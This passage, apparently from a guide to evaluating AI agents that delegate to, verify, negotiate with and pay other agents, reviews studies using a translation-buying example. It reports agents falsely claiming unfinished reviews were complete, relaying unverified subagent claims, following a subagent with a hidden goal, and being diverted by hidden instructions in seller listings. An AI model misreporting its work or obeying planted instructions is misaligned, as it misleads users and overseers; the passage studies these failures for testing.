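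Subagents also share the user's goal, in principle. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents in an open market may act for other people or organisations whose objectives are unknown, and may withhold information. A provider with an excellent record on other people's work could be the wrong choice for the manufacturer's sales forecasts if it also works for a competitor. Neither MS-Eval nor DecisionBench includes this kind of conflict.

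*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to a real purchase because agents choose among simulated sellers with different prices and deliveries and pay with real digital currency. A fuller test of delegation would also let the agent do the work itself. It could offer the same job at several sizes, use a pool in which the best provider is only sometimes worth hiring, and score each decision by the money it gained or lost for the user.

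## Testing how the agent checks providers and their work

The manufacturer's agent caught the error in the fourth filing by adding up the columns. The trial page before hiring had given it some reason to trust the translator, but couldn't show whether this filing was right. A test of checking has to count both how often the agent accepts wrong work and how often it refuses correct work. The main published experiments use helpers and roles that the testers supplied, so they show how agents judge other agents' work but not how they treat a stranger they are paying.

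### Planting errors in the work

The tester starts with work known to be correct, such as professional translations of the twelve filings, and makes a second copy of each with one error added. A simulated provider returns one of the two copies, chosen at random, and the agent accepts or rejects it. The copies are otherwise identical, so any difference in how often the agent accepts them comes from the error or from chance.

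The errors should call for different checks. Otherwise an agent that only ever adds up columns will look better than it is.

| Planted error | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| One division's sales in the wrong unit | Adding up the column |
| "May fall" translated as "will fall" | Comparing the sentence with the original |
| The last table left out | Comparing the list of contents |
| A reference to a document that doesn't exist | Looking it up |

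The made-up reference follows an example in *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for how agents could settle accounts with one another. In that example, a specialist agent returns a tidy contract and reports that it checked every authority, although one of the cited cases doesn't exist.

A planted error also has to be findable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a good way to check this. The researchers planted defects in sets of files that agents had to review, and listed in advance every file and line that a reader would need to recognise each defect. They then confirmed that a model shown only those files reported the defect, and that it reported nothing when the defect had been repaired or any one of the files was missing.

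The answer key needs the same care. *Veritas* (2026) tests the automatic grader of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, by feeding it near-misses, which are runs where the agent skips a required step or gets one value slightly wrong. On 33 of 146 tasks, the grader passed at least one near-miss, though it correctly failed a run in which the agent did nothing. On those tasks, it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses. If a tester used such a grader as the answer key, an agent that rightly rejected a near-miss the grader had passed would lose points for a false rejection.

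The tester should also log what the agent opens before it decides. In the file reviews, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their working text, and 1.8% of the time when some of that evidence had not appeared there. An agent that accepts a bad filing without opening the original has a different fault from one that opens it and misses the error.

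But an agent can open a file without checking its contents. One planted defect was a faulty step in a mathematical proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and described the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file, but they haven't established this. An agent checking a sales table could make the same mistake if it knows roughly what the table should look like.

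A tester can also vary the provider's covering note. If the agent accepts the same bad translation more often when the note includes a claim that someone has verified every figure, it is relying on the note. A similar test works when the provider hires a helper. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegating agent check both its provider's work and the signed statement that the provider obtained after checking the helper's work. A tester can plant an error in work covered by a valid statement and see whether the agent still finds it.

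If an agent accepts 10 of 50 bad filings, its measured false acceptance rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 11% to 33%, so comparing similar agents takes several hundred planted errors. These should be spread thinly among good filings, because an agent that keeps finding errors may start to check more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

### False acceptance and false rejection

The two rates have different denominators:

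false acceptance rate = wrong work accepted / all wrong work

false rejection rate = right work rejected / all right work

As with under- and over-delegation, a tester has to publish both rates, since an agent that accepts everything never rejects good work.

Suppose that providers get 70% of filings right, and that the agent's check catches 80% of the bad filings and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 filings:

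| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Rejected | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 69 filings the agent accepted, 63 (91%) are right, compared with 70% without the check. The agent also refused 31 filings, including seven good ones, and has to send them back or give them to someone else.

More generally, if *q* is the share of work that is right, *a* is the false acceptance rate and *r* is the false rejection rate, then

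share of accepted work that is right = *q*(1 − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*)

When providers get only 40% of filings right, 75% of the filings accepted by the same check are correct. When providers get 95% right, 99% of the accepted filings are correct, but so are 70% of the rejected ones. Because the quality of accepted work depends on the providers as well as the check, the two error rates are a better basis for comparing agents.

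Published checks have done worse than the one in the example. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes a verifier that examined an agent's finished retail tasks. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92 right ones (17%). Of all the outcomes, 40% were right, compared with 58% of those the verifier accepted. The verifier was part of the same system as the agent, so it was checking in-house work.

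*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to delegation by splitting software tasks among three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code from a shorter brief, and a verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's logs before passing or failing the work. The verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader. Every verifier model rejected fewer than 19% of good submissions.

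The published counts imply that 777 of the submissions with a verdict were wrong and 306 were correct. Even if the verifiers had approved all 306 correct ones, only 44% of the work they approved would have been correct.

Some of this is due to the set-up, because the verifiers could read the code but not run it, which ruled out the most useful check on a program. They were also small models, with false acceptance rates of 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models may do better. But two of the common faults had little to do with the difficulty of the task. Haiku often approved work without looking at the evidence, and Gemini often repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished.

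Verifiers gave no verdict in another 942 runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that the false acceptance rate falls to 22.3% if these runs count as failures to approve, apparently assuming that all 942 submissions were wrong. Testers should decide beforehand how to treat a missing verdict. It does no harm if the provider is paid only after approval, but it amounts to acceptance if payment goes through automatically after a day.

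### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a filing makes sense if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of the check and of the good work it rejects. Let *L* be what the manufacturer saves when the agent catches a wrong filing, after paying for a replacement. Let *F* be the cost of rejecting a right one, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss per filing is (1 − *q*)*L*. With a check, it is *c* + (1 − *q*)*aL* + *qrF*. The check therefore pays when

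(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)*L* > *c* + *qrF*

Suppose *L* is $10 and *F* is $3. With the error rates from the example, the check avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × $10 = $2.40 per filing, and false rejections cost 0.7 × 0.1 × $3 = $0.21, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $2.19 for the check. If the providers get 95% of filings right, that limit falls to about 11 cents. A 50-cent check is worthwhile only if providers get less than about 90% of filings right.

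Agents can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as effort that catches the obvious errors first, after which finding more requires more expensive methods, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. Adding up the columns might cost 5 cents per filing and catch half of the errors. If 30% of filings are wrong and catching an error saves $10, that check saves an average of $1.50 per filing. A second translation might cost $3 and catch another 40% of the errors, but it would save only $1.20 more per filing. It is worth buying only if catching an error saves more than $25.

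A tester can use this to see whether an agent checks more carefully when an error would do more harm or is more likely. The tester can vary whether the same filing is for an internal note or a published report, and whether the translator has a good record or none. An agent that spends 50 cents checking the filing in every case isn't weighing the cost of checking against the cost of errors. The score compares the total cost of the agent's checks, the errors it accepted and the good work it rejected with the lowest total that any level of checking would have achieved.

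Checking can also change what a paid provider does. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a buyer could save money by checking only some of the work, but a provider who expects few checks may not keep to the contract. Suppose careless work saves the translator $1 per filing and always leaves an error, and a rejection costs it the $2 fee. The check rejects 80% of careless filings and 10% of careful ones. If the agent checks a share *p* of the filings, carelessness raises the chance of rejection by 0.7*p*, which costs the translator an average of $1.40*p* per filing. That exceeds the $1 saved only if the agent checks more than about 71% of the filings.

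A test with subagents can't measure this effect, because subagents have no fee to lose. A test could instead use a simulated translator that becomes careless after the agent leaves two filings unchecked. This would show whether the agent keeps checking a provider it has begun to trust.

A poor check can be worse than none, even if it is free. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, Kim and colleagues found that removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. They suggest that verifiers sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would otherwise have passed. In such cases, a false rejection also damages good work, and that loss can be much greater than the price of a replacement.

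### Reports that unfinished work is finished

*RAILS* treats a provider's own report as the weakest kind of evidence, although relying on it spares the agent the work of checking. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a report of completion is accepted only after the observed state of the system confirms it.

The file-review study from September 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gives an idea of how unreliable such reports can be. It covers 1,140 runs by 12 models on five kinds of review, including a security audit and the vetting of mathematical proofs. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even though the study counted a whole file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's working text.

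The agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates apply to long, tedious jobs. The researchers made their scenarios large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, but long, tedious jobs are also the ones people most want to hand over.

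When Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 could choose whether to use subagents, they falsely reported 24 of 43 incomplete reviews as complete when they used them (55.8%), compared with 63 of 85 when they didn't (74.1%). This comparison is observational, so it doesn't establish that using subagents makes reports more honest. The agents delegated more in some scenarios than in others, and the difference may come from the scenarios.

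The same researchers also ran the controlled experiment that either required or prohibited subagents, with 600 runs under each condition.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Of these, falsely claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of these, misleading in either way | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

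The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The third row supports this, but it compares different sets of reviews. Subagents may have completed the easier reviews and left the harder ones, where agents might have been less candid anyway. The last row, which follows from the researchers' counts, avoids this problem because it includes every run. A user who can't tell which reviews are incomplete would have been misled less often with subagents, mainly because more of the work got done.

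A delegating agent can add further errors when it passes on a subagent's report. The study cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A test should therefore compare the delegating agent's final report with the provider's logs as well as its report.

### When one agent contradicts another

Agents sometimes carry on despite evidence that something is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample also leaves out every run that an agent rescued by heeding a warning, so the figures don't measure how often agents ignore warnings in general.

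*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a delegating agent directs four subagents that the testers supplied. Three work for the user, and the fourth has a private goal, such as ignoring a danger or gaining control of the work. The delegating agent can't inspect or change the files itself, so it has to decide whose report to believe and whom to let act. The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and harness and got 27,826 usable runs.

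When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the delegating agent still adopted the risky advice or let the risky subagent carry out the work in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. The rates ranged from 48% to 100%.

The average may be based on a small part of the data. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, fewer than 3% of the total, in which the delegating agent kept relying on a response after evidence had contradicted it. In many other runs, the agent never received any contradicting evidence. A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean a lot of harm. Kimi-K2.6 acted on the risky advice every time, but its harm score of 13.6 out of 100 was among the lowest.

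When one of four subagents recommended something dangerous, requiring the agent to consult all four cut the share of tasks in which it adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. The share in which the danger spread fell by only about five percentage points. A safer answer was available in 84.0% of the tasks where the agent consulted all four, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

One reason is that the extra reports didn't all agree. With all four consulted, the share of tasks with evidence against the risky advice rose from 16.2% to 35.2%, but the share with evidence in its favour also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%. A subagent that works for the user can still overlook the danger and endorse the plan.

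When the agent changed its decision before anyone had acted, the danger spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards, though the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A test should therefore record whether each check came before or after the first action that the agent couldn't undo.

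### Names, labels and three defences

TrustFork also varies the identity that the delegating agent sees for each subagent, which can differ from the model doing the work. Some labels give a model name, and others describe the subagent as more or less capable, or as from the same model family as the delegating agent or a different one.

The agent obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on whose advice the agent later chose to carry out. It acted on the risky response in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

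Labels may not explain all of this, because in the paper's paired examples the set of models behind the subagents changes along with the label. A cleaner test would keep the models, their order and the risky subagent's instructions the same and swap only the labels. For outside providers, the test could put a well-known company's name on an unknown translator's card and measure how much the false acceptance rate rises.

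Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one delegating model, Minimax-M3. They hid the subagents' identities, proved that the identities were genuine, or required a check before any change to the files. They scored the runs on eight measures in each of three harnesses, which gave 24 comparisons with the undefended system. The harm scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse.

| Defence | Harm in OpenCode | Harm in OpenClaw | Harm in Pi | Comparisons improved |
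|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | |
| Identities hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 of 24 |
| Identities proved | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 of 24 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 of 24 |

Hiding identities helped most consistently, as the researchers say, but harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. On these figures, none of the defences reliably prevents harm, even if hiding identities somewhat improves the agent's decisions.

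Proving providers' identities did not reduce harm in any harness. This is a concern for markets that rely on signed agent cards, because a signature may lead the agent to trust a provider's work more than it should.

Requiring a check worked poorly in OpenClaw, probably because the agent had little to check with. The agent received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks there, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode. The check also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

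A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged all these runs. On 96 runs that experts also scored, its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.72 for harm and 0.74 for how far the agent gave authority to a subagent without good evidence. The judge and the experts agreed on whether the agent had acted on contradicted advice in 92.7% of runs (kappa 0.72), which means they disagreed on seven. These figures imply that the agent acted on contradicted advice in only about 15 of the 96 runs. The judge seems good enough to detect large differences between systems, but its exact rate for any one system is less reliable.

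TrustFork can't show what the delegating agents would have done if they could have opened the files themselves. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) hypothesize that delegation can remove an agent's occasion to verify, even though the agent checks well when it reads the source itself.

A tester could examine this by presenting the same planted errors under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets only the translation. In the second, it can also open the original filing. In the third, it must read the original before deciding. If false acceptance is high in the first two conditions and low in the third, the agent can check the work but doesn't do so unprompted, and an instruction to open the original might be enough. If false acceptance is high in all three, the agent can't recognise the errors even after reading the original, and the manufacturer needs a better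 checker.

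## Testing how the agent agrees terms and pays

Even with a reliable check, the manufacturer's agent has to buy its translations at a sensible price. An agent that judges work well can still take the first offer, overrun its budget, or pay before the work arrives. Most of the published evidence comes from simulated markets, where sellers set prices and pursue their own profit as real providers do, but don't represent real businesses or receive real money.

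### What to record

In a simulated market, the tester can give each provider a lowest acceptable price that the agent can't see. The tester then knows the best deal the agent could have had. Five records cover most of what matters:

| Record | How to calculate it | In the heat-pump job |
|---|---|---|
| Offers compared | Suitable offers the agent had read when it committed | Two |
| Price against the best available | Price paid, divided by the lowest price an equally good provider would have accepted | If the first translator would have taken $1.60, the agent paid 25% too much at $2 |
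| Spending limits kept | Share of runs within budget, with blocked attempts to overspend counted as failures | $33 spent out of $40 |
| Payment tied to acceptance | Share of fees the agent owes only after accepting the work | All of the first translator's fees |
| Cost per correct deliverable | All spending, divided by the number of correct results | $33 / 12 = $2.75, if all twelve filings are right |

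Some tests should make a good deal impossible. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) gives buyers one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. For a translator that charges $3 and has costs of $2, the budgets would be $3.60, $3, $2.50, $2 and $1.60. With the lowest budget, any agreement means the buyer exceeded its budget or the seller took a loss, so the buyer should normally walk away.

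The share of negotiations that end in a deal is therefore a poor score by itself, and it also doesn't measure delay. In the simulated procurement talks of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 98.4% of the time when the buyer moved first, and achieved 94.8% of the possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds where ideal bargainers would have needed one, and after the researchers deducted for the delay, only 66.7% of the gain was left. The size of that loss depends on how much the researchers deducted for each round, so a tester should publish the number of rounds as well.

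### Cost per correct deliverable

A low fee is no bargain if the agent has to keep buying the same filing. Suppose the agent retries until it gets a correct result, pays for every attempt, and spends 50 cents checking each one. If attempts are independent and the check is perfect, then

cost per correct deliverable = (fee + cost of check) / chance that an attempt is right

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes the same calculation for language models, with the cost of running the model in place of the fee. With $0.50 in other costs per attempt, a $2 provider that is right 60% of the time costs $2.50 / 0.60 = $4.17 per correct result. A $3 provider that is right 95% of the time costs less, at $3.50 / 0.95 = $3.68.

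The terms of payment can reverse this. If the agent pays only for work it accepts, it pays the fee once and the checking cost on every attempt:

| | $2 provider, right 60% of the time | $3 provider, right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| Cost if the agent pays for every attempt | $4.17 | $3.68 |
| Cost if the agent pays only for accepted work | $2.83 | $3.53 |

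The less reliable provider now looks better, but it earns only $1.20 per attempt. To earn $2 per attempt, it would have to raise its fee to $3.33, which brings the cost back to $4.17. Payment on acceptance saves the buyer money only if the provider doesn't raise its fee to cover failed attempts. A test in which simulated providers never adjust their prices will make this term look more valuable than it is.

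Attempts may also not be independent, as when the translator sent back the fourth filing with the same error. Suppose a provider is right 60% of the time because it always succeeds on six filings out of ten and never on the other four. If the agent pays for every attempt and gives up after two, it spends $35 on the ten filings and gets six correct ones, at $5.83 each. *Cost-of-Pass* allows for this by calculating the cost separately for each problem, and the cost is infinite for a problem the model can't solve. A tester should therefore limit the number of attempts.

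The measure also rewards agents that don't check the work they receive. An agent that accepts everything from the $2 provider spends $3.33 per correct filing, which looks better than $4.17, but four in ten of the filings it delivers are wrong, so the number of wrong deliverables has to appear next to the cost.

### Buying from a fixed price list

The simplest purchasing test has prices but no sellers to talk to. In the procurement task from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), an agent gets a budget and a price list for bundles, such as $2 for two units of product A and three of product B. In each of 100 rounds, it proposes a purchase plan and then learns how good the plan was. A simple formula determines each plan's value, and the agent has to learn it from this feedback.

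| Model | Basic | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.8 | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 38.3 | 9.0 |

Each score is an average over 12 price lists, and 100 means the agent found the best possible plan. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the scoring method is still useful. Fish and colleagues point out that a chatbot that scores 70% on an exam may still be useful, but an agent that scores 70% here gets the buyer 30% less value than the same budget could have bought. In a business with thin margins, an agent might need 90% or 95% to be worth using.

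The task never penalises a bad purchase, since the score depends only on the quality of the best or final plan. The manufacturer's agent would have had to pay for all 100 experiments. A version for hiring agents could deduct the cost of each trial from the budget, which would also test whether the agent stops experimenting at the right time.

### Sellers that make offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) added sellers that talk. In this simulated market from Microsoft, buying agents act for customers and selling agents act for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A buyer searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Like providers, the sellers have their own prices and private information, but they sell meals and services, and they deliver nothing the buyer could check.

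Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The value of a purchase to the customer is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $16 on average has a value of $32. A customer who buys it for $14 at a restaurant that meets every request gains $18, but one who pays $12 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses the whole $12. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

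The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than buying the cheapest matching meal without asking about extras. This suggests that talking to sellers helped, since that was how buyers could learn about the extras.

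Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In Microsoft's summary of the project, Claude's welfare fell from 1,800 to 600 units. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't generally lead to better purchases.

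#### The first offer

Buyers also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and the third offer's share was usually close to zero. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. That overstates the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. These percentages match 9 and 2 purchases out of 15, so the samples may have been small.

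More importantly, the result may not show that buyers gave up quality. In the companion test of whether buyers favour businesses listed first, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer and saved time. A clearer test would have the offers improve as they arrive, for example $4, then $3, then $2 for the same work, and charge the agent a known amount for waiting. The loss from accepting too early could then be measured in dollars.

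The researchers suspect that the habit of accepting the first offer helps explain why welfare falls when buyers have more options. A buyer with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, so an early offer is more likely to be a bad one. A tester could check this by holding back every offer until all the businesses had replied. If welfare with 100 results recovered, the drop came from accepting offers too early. If it didn't, the agent was probably contacting the wrong businesses.

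Sellers could also win business by manipulating the buyer. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors and hidden instructions to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

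Nobody appears to have rerun the same market with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of this still holds. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, interprets a model's choices as preferences only if the model first passes a check for the first-offer effect. This is a sensible precaution for any purchasing test, because an agent that always takes the first offer can look price-conscious when the cheapest seller replies first.

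### A market in which agents do the work

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a market where agents hire each other for real tasks. It has 25 agents built on five small models, and each starts with $1 and one of five areas of skill. In each round, every agent receives two tasks and has to hire another agent for both. Other agents submit sealed bids with a price and a proposal. The winner picks a Claude model and a level of effort, and a subagent does the work. The buyer inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the bid. This percentage goes on both parties' records, where future partners can see it. Every six rounds, a copy of the richest agent replaces the poorest.

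After 24 rounds, the agents had an average of $166.0 each, compared with $50.5 in a version where every agent did its own tasks. The paper reports this as 3.2 times the wealth. The share of tasks completed successfully rose much less, from 49.7% to 59.3%.

Part of the difference in wealth comes from the payment rules. In the market, the hiring agent receives the full reward for a task even if the work is wrong. An agent working alone receives a reward in proportion to its grade. Take a task with a $5 reward, a winning bid of $3 and $1 of execution costs, and ignore the cost of deliberating:

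| | Market: buyer's profit | Market: contractor's profit | Market: total | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work is right, buyer pays in full | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Work is wrong, buyer pays half | $3.50 | $0.50 | $4.00 | −$1.00 |

The two trading agents earn $4 together whether the work is right or wrong. The buyer earns more when the work fails, so an agent could get rich by hiring badly and paying the minimum, at least until its reputation suffered. Agents working alone had an average grade of 0.459, so they collected roughly half of the available rewards. Paying them in full would have about doubled their income without any trade. The higher success rate is therefore better evidence than wealth that trade helped. A fairer comparison of wealth would pay agents for graded quality in both versions.

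#### Disputes and market rules

The dispute rate is also easy to misread, because disputes can be justified. The paper counts any payment below 95% of the bid as a dispute and treats disputes as friction. Buyers disputed 42% of transactions, but 41% of the work scored below half on an automatic grader, so a buyer who judged perfectly would have disputed about as often. Telling agents to be honest increased disputes, and some of that increase may have been accurate judgement. Payment errors are more informative. Buyers underpaid 14% of adequate work, and they paid an average of 59% of the bid for complete failures when they could have paid 50%.

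Liu and colleagues then changed one rule at a time. When agents could see each other's model family, the share of trade between different families fell from 86% to 67%. Random pairing would give 83%, so family had little effect on whom agents traded with before they could see it. They conclude that this destroyed the gains from specialisation. That conclusion isn't obvious, because an agent's skill area is separate from its model family, and all contractors use the same three Claude models for the work.

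Stronger competition, with three agents removed every three rounds, made every tested measure worse. The paper calls this tripled pressure, though it removes six times as many agents per round. Each of these variations ran only once, and average wealth ranged from $153.6 to $177.0 across three runs of the standard market. The large shift in trade is unlikely to be chance, but confirming the smaller effects would take repeated runs.

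The form of auction can also change an agent's earnings, even if its skill stays the same. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which agents bid for the right to answer a prompt and the winner pays its bid. Bidders have a reason to offer less than the job is worth to them, so the job can go to a less suitable agent. In the worst case this loses about 37% of the total value, though losses in simulations were often much smaller.

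An agent's results can also change with its competitors. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users chose among competing question-answering systems and returned to those that had answered correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it had been there from the start, but only 36.0% when it joined halfway through against the same six competitors.

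A tester can keep the market constant, for example by using a fixed pool of providers, and repeat the comparison under two or three sets of rules to see whether the rules change the ranking. This needn't be very expensive, because Diagon can reuse stored results when an agent hires a contractor for a task that the same kind of contractor has already done. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of simulated markets for tools, also publishes its records so that others can rerun the market without running the tools.

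### What the provider does out of sight

Diagon's buyers see the finished work but not how much effort went into it. This creates what economists call moral hazard, in which one party chooses how careful to be and another bears much of the loss from carelessness. The translator in the heat-pump job could promise its best model, use its cheapest, and keep the difference. Charging by the token, as many AI services do, doesn't solve this, because it gives the provider a reason to use more tokens than the job needs or to switch secretly to a cheaper model.

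*Contracting for LLM Delegation* works out what a provider would do if it instead received a share of the value of the result. The provider secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens *x* to spend, and the buyer sees only the accuracy *q*:

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

*M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token therefore adds less accuracy than the one before. If the provider receives a share *α* of the value and pays *c* per token, it maximises *αq*(*x*) − *cx*. A larger share makes it worthwhile to use more tokens and, above a certain threshold, the better model.

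The paper fitted these curves to small open models answering mathematics questions. The table applies the paper's figures to a provider choosing between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger model costs four times as much per token, and the work is worth one unit per percentage point of accuracy.

| Provider's share | Model it chooses | Accuracy | Value left for the buyer |
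|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 30% | Smaller | 47% | 33 |
| 37% | Larger | 71% | 44 |

Raising the share from 14% to 30% mostly wastes the buyer's money, because the provider keeps using the smaller model. At about 37%, the provider switches to the larger one, and the buyer is better off than with the contract that pays the provider least. A real buyer would struggle to find this threshold without knowing the provider's costs.

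In the paper's experiment, a simple learning program played the provider and switched models at 41%, fairly close to the prediction. This supports the calculation, but the program had only two models to choose from, and the main analysis assumes that checking the work is free. The experiment doesn't show that commercial agents respond to contracts the same way.

A tester can reproduce the problem with a simulated translator that secretly switches to a weaker model if its fee falls too low. Suppose the $3 translator from the earlier example is right 95% of the time at full price, but only 60% of the time once the agent bargains it down to $2. If the agent pays for every attempt, the discount raises the cost per correct filing from $3.68 to $4.17. A test that scored only the negotiated price would still reward the agent for getting the discount.

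*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents as buyers and sellers in simulated markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In one-off trades, sellers often set prices at which a buyer could expect to lose money, and many markets broke down. In repeated trades, prices fell and buyers returned, but sellers were able to commit widespread fraud because buyers seemed to look mainly at the price. The buyers largely ignored what the sellers' profit margins implied about their incentive to cheat. A test of agreeing terms should therefore include two offers at the same price, only one of which gives the provider a reason to do the job properly.

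### What payment records can show

Payment protocols could supply some of the evidence for these scores. According to Bansal and colleagues, Google's Agent Payment Protocol (AP2), developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for purchases by agents. If a mandate states what the user authorised, a tester can compare it with what the agent bought and paid. The signature also makes it harder to change the spending limit afterwards.

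In the Magentic Marketplace protocol, each offer lists items, quantities and prices, and each payment message contains the identifier of the offer the buyer accepted. If the tester also logs when each message arrived, the tester can see which other offers the agent had received when it paid, and whether any of them was cheaper.

These records don't show whether the work was right or whether the agent looked at it before paying. To find out, the tester has to match the payment to the agent's own log. If the agent paid for a filing at 10:02 and first opened it at 10:05, the payment didn't depend on a check, even if the contract said "payable on acceptance".

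## Testing how the agent coordinates several providers

The manufacturer's agent has agreed terms with its translator, but the report also needs retail prices, charts, and a summary that brings everything together. The report can still be bad even if each provider does a good job. To prevent that, the agent has to split the task sensibly, brief each provider, put dependent parts in the right order, and combine the results. The published tests of these skills all use subagents or other in-house teams, so they involve no prices or competing interests.

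To tell which of these four skills let the agent down, the tester needs a log with the right details:

| Skill | What the log must show | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Every part the agent assigned, and to whom | Share of the requirements that exactly one helper covers |
| Briefing | The exact text and files each helper received | Share of the facts a helper needed that its brief contained |
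| Ordering | When each part started and finished, and which version of its inputs it used | Share of dependent parts that started with finished inputs, and time lost to needless waiting |
| Combining | Each helper's report, and the source of each claim in the final answer | Share of correct findings the agent kept, and of wrong ones it removed |

If two helpers both collect retail prices and nobody collects import figures, the split has an overlap and a gap. The sales chart depends on the translated filings, but the import chart doesn't. An agent that starts the sales chart before the translations are ready will draw it from missing or wrong figures, and one that delays the import chart until then wastes time.

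Replaying the runs with a mistake corrected shows how much it mattered, which the log alone can't show. If the success rate rises from 60% to 75% when an expert rewrites the agent's briefs, poor briefing had lowered it by 15 percentage points.

### What SwarmBench compares

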